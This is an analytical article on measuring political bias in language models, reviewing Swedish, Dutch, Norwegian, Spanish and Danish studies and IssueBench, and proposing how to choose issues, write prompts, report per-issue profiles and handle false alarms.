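| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| Deport foreigners at once, even for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
| Make health and school staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

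None of the five leading chatbots wrote mainly against any of the 107 propositions, probably in part because of how the prompts were worded. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that they support imprisoning children. The supposedly neutral prompt about the euro asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt it, which is close to a request for support. In the American study, where the neutral version only named the subject, every model wrote consistently against more than 20 issues.

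The two gender propositions show how to separate a stance from a habit of agreeing. They pull in roughly opposite directions, so a model with a real stance should favour one and oppose the other:

stance = (score on the proposition − score on its opposite) / 2

agreement = (score on the proposition + score on its opposite) / 2

Measured as support for the third legal gender, Grok's stance is (−0.46 − 1.92) / 2 = −1.19, and the other models' average stance is 0.02. Their agreement scores are similar, at 0.73 for Grok and 0.81 for the others. So the other models' apparent support for both propositions nearly cancels out, while Grok's conservative stance remains. This is only a rough check, because the propositions are not exact opposites. The prison questions are not paired with an opposing proposition, so it is harder to tell how much of the support they show is real.

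Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, whose positions the quizzes code as −2, −1, +1 or +2. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52. But a model that was neutral on everything would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to whichever party gave the mildest answers. ChatGPT's model wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 propositions, so its nearest party may depend more on how firmly the parties answered than on the model's own positions.

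The differences were also small, and after a correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Even Grok, which took a firm line on migration and crime, was almost exactly as close to the Social Democrats as to the Moderates, the main party of the right. A test that reported only the nearest party would have missed Grok's most distinctive positions.

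### What a country with many parties adds

With two parties, any pattern of support fits a left-right axis, because the parties either agree or disagree. With eight parties, there are 256 patterns, and only 16 of them fit a given left-right order with a single dividing line between supporters and opponents. A researcher can therefore often see from the party positions alone that an issue does not follow the axis.

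The third legal gender is an example. The Left Party, the Greens and the Centre Party supported it, while the Social Democrats, the Liberals, the Moderates, the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats opposed it. In the usual left-right order, the Social Democrats stand between the Greens and the Centre Party, so no single line separates supporters from opponents. A single line would separate them if the Social Democrats and the Centre Party swapped places, as they might on a cultural axis. In a two-party country, this dispute could be hidden inside one large party of the left.

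With more parties, a model can also be placed on a political map. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* used 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. The researchers removed the introductory arguments from each motion and told the models to vote for or against the rest. On the Spanish motions, the models could also abstain.

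To turn these votes into positions, they started with experts' ratings of real parties on the economic and cultural axes. They used a statistical method called partial least squares to find the combinations of votes that best matched the ratings, then applied the same combinations to each model's votes. A model that voted exactly like a Dutch party would get about the same position.

In the Dutch results, the models scored 4 to 6 on the economic axis, in the same range as progressive and centre-left parties. On the cultural axis, where higher numbers are more traditional, those parties scored about 1 to 2 and the models about 5 to 6, closer to the Christian Democrats. This could be a real combination of views that none of the progressive parties holds.

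It could also be noise. If a model votes with the progressive parties on some motions and more or less at random on others, the method will tend to place it nearer the middle of the map. This is plausible because several of the smaller models often gave "for" and "against" similar probabilities. Direct comparisons of votes also found high agreement with left-wing and progressive Dutch parties, despite the models' distance from them on the cultural axis. The models were fairly old or small, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini among the strongest. The main results are broken down by party and axis, so they don't show how the models voted on surveillance, policing or drugs specifically.

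A party's votes also don't always reflect its beliefs. A coalition party that dislikes a surveillance law may vote for it to keep the government together. A test based on votes will then place a model that opposes the law far from that party, even if most of the party's supporters oppose the law too. Opposition parties may likewise vote against a bill mainly because the government proposed it.

The Spanish data also don't show splits inside parties, because the researchers reduced more than 270,000 individual votes to one position per party, based on how most of its members voted. A party that divided 55 to 45 is recorded the same way as a unanimous one. The Swedish quizzes are less affected by the pressure of coalition voting because they draw on parties' own answers, manifestos and expert opinion, but they also give each party a single position.

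A Danish study from 2026 found a lean that is hard to describe as left or right. The researchers gave models statements from tests that Danish candidates answer before elections, according to *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen news release. All the models were at the centre or left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

The researchers then built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each should vote for. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the free-market right. Coding these parties as −1, 0 and +1 would give an average of zero if each received the same number of extra recommendations. That average would look balanced even though some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark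 Democrats their first choice. The University of Copenhagen does not give results for individual issues, although the study also has an axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

### Whether models share a stance that fits no party

Models seem to resemble one another. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), *IssueBench* found that any two models' answers differed by less than 0.03 on an average issue. The models' shared opposition to the death penalty, an issue that divides Democrats, is the closest these studies come to finding a common stance that a party label describes badly.

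But one of the two issues on which those models differed most was a civil liberties issue, internet restrictions in China. Most of the models criticized the restrictions, while the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek were often neutral. Models that are similar on the average issue may therefore still differ on surveillance.

Models also seem to have become easier to tell apart, although the Swedish and American studies are not directly comparable. Across all 107 Swedish propositions, the scores of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral followed a similar pattern. Grok ranked the propositions differently, and ChatGPT's model was more neutral than the rest.

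These studies give no direct evidence of a shared lean on surveillance or drugs, but one is possible and would not be difficult to look for.

### How to choose the issues

A test that covers divided parties needs to choose its issues by both the gap between the parties and the size of the smaller camp within each party. Peng and colleagues instead sorted their nine topics into highly polarised and less polarised groups. The topics did not include surveillance, policing or drugs.

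The "less polarised" label groups consensus issues together with cross-cutting ones. It is also debatable for climate change, on which American parties have often disagreed sharply. Sorting specific questions by current survey results would avoid both problems.

Topics with a small party gap are still worth including. Peng and colleagues found that most of the 43 models they tested leaned left or centre-left on the polarised topics but varied in how they engaged with the less polarised ones. Neither size nor open availability strongly predicted a model's behaviour, so researchers have to test each model.

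Suppose a researcher wants to cover 200 issues, with one question on each. If 10,000 people each answered 20 questions, every question would get 1,000 answers. With about 375 Democrats and 375 Republicans among them, the margin of error would be roughly 5 points for each party. The researcher could then include in the test, say, 100 issues on which at least 30% of each party was on each side. Asking some of the same people again a few weeks later would help remove questions on which few people have a settled view.

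### How to write the prompts

Each issue needs a neutral request and one request from each camp. For warrants, these could be requests for an article about warrant requirements, a speech supporting them and a speech opposing them. The article is a position test, and the two speeches together are a treatment test.

Tests of what models write by default and tests of what they write on request can give different results, so one cannot replace the other. In the Swedish study, the models followed instructions to write against a proposition 97% to 99% of the time and in favour 83% to 93% of the time, so they would usually help either side, whatever they wrote by default. *IssueBench* found that older models were less flexible. The more one-sidedly they favoured something by default, the less often they wrote a purely critical text about it on request.

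The prompts should leave out party names, because models react to them. In the parliamentary study, the researchers showed the models the same motions with different parties named as the sponsor and measured:

party effect = share of "for" votes with the party named − share without a name

If a model backed 60% of motions with no party named and 52% when they were attributed to a certain party, the effect of the attribution would be −8 points. Most of the models supported motions less often when they were attributed to right-wing parties, and this effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries.

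The number of prompts is manageable. *IssueBench* found that 250 templates with one answer each gave nearly the same results as 1,000 templates with five answers each, at a twentieth of the cost. For 200 issues, that means:

200 issues × 3 requests × 250 templates = 150,000 prompts per model

An issue with three camps would need another 250 prompts.

### How to report the results

The result should be a profile with a separate entry for each issue. The invented example below shows three entries for one model.

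| | Raise the minimum wage | Require warrants for searches of messages | Legalise marijuana sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats in favour | 88% | 55% | 68% |
| Republicans in favour | 35% | 52% | 45% |
| Neutral requests: texts in favour | 25% | 5% | 20% |
| Neutral requests: balanced texts | 55% | 25% | 65% |
| Neutral requests: texts against | 20% | 70% | 15% |
| Side that got weaker speeches | Neither | Supporters | Neither |

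This model would get a moderate left-right score, and its lean against warrants would have little effect on an average over 200 issues, as with the developers' own tests. The profile would show that lean in the warrant column.

The profile should also give the date of the survey, because an issue can leave the cross-cutting group quickly. The parties moved far apart on renewing Section 702 in only two years. If the researcher has stored the model's answers as "for" and "against" rather than "left" and "right", they can update the party figures without testing the model again, but a new version of the model requires a new test. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded model identifiers and collection dates because a developer can change a model without changing its name.

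### How many alarms would be false

Testing many issues separately produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level of significance, a model with no lean on an issue still has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. If it had no lean on any of 200 issues, the expected number of false alarms would be:

200 × 0.05 = 10

The actual number would usually be between 4 and 16, and the chance of getting none would be less than one in 10,000. A critic who wanted to accuse a fair model of bias could publish the ten worst results.

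When a model has real leans, a smaller share of the test's flags are false, but that share can still be large. Suppose a model leans on 20 of the 200 issues and the test detects 80% of those leans. The test would flag 16 issues correctly and about nine of the other 180 by mistake, so more than a third of its flags would be false.

One solution is to demand stronger evidence, as the Swedish study did by applying the Holm correction to its comparisons between parties. Eight parties make 28 pairs for each model, so the strongest result needs a p-value below 0.05 / 28, or about 0.0018, instead of 0.05. Without the correction, the researchers could have expected about eight false findings across the six models even if no model was closer to one party than another. With 200 issues, the threshold for the strongest result would be 0.00025. The correction keeps the chance of any false finding at 5%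 or less, but the test would miss more of the weaker leans.

Repeating the test on the flagged issues is probably better. In the example, the researcher would retest 25 issues with new prompts. About 13 of the 16 real leans would show up again, but on average fewer than one of the nine false alarms would. The second round would be only an eighth the size of the first.

The new prompts have to describe the issue in different words. Otherwise, a loaded phrase that pushed all 250 answers in one direction would push the new answers the same way, and the researcher would mistake the effect of the wording for confirmation of a lean.

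Statistical significance also doesn't show that a lean is large enough to matter. If all 250 texts took a side, a split of about 57% to 43% would be significant, but few users would notice it. A researcher could require that at least half of all the texts, including the balanced ones, favour the same side.

### Who chooses and who is accountable

Whoever picks the issues can influence the result. A privacy campaigner might include 20 questions about surveillance, and a party might leave out the subjects that embarrass it. None of the existing sources of issues is neutral. Chat records reflect what users happened to ask. Quiz designers have reason to prefer questions that separate the parties when they write voting quizzes. Researchers who use parliamentary motions don't have to pick topics by hand, but politicians decide what to propose.

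The best protection is probably to combine these sources and publish the selection rule before testing any model. Reporting a profile instead of an average also limits the damage from a bad choice, because twenty extra questions about surveillance would distort an average but leave the result for marijuana unchanged. The wording of the survey questions remains a problem, since it can determine whether surveillance counts as cross-cutting, as the answers about gun owners and suspected terrorists showed.

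Another fair objection is that nobody can hold a company to 200 separate results. A buyer wants to know whether a model passes, and a developer could quote only the results that look good.

Limiting the number of issues on which a model takes one side would answer part of this objection. For example, a contract could require that a model consistently take one side on no more than five of the 100 cross-cutting issues after retesting, and that the developer publish the list. But a count gives every issue equal weight, and the limit of five would be arbitrary.

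The Swedish results suggest that such a standard is not impossibly strict. Given neutral requests, ChatGPT's model wrote consistently or mostly one-sided texts on only seven of the 107 propositions, compared with 50 for Grok. A developer could try to pass by making its model bland, but the speeches for each camp would reveal a model that avoided taking sides even when asked. ChatGPT's model wrote the requested supportive text 83% of the time and the requested critical text 98% of the time.
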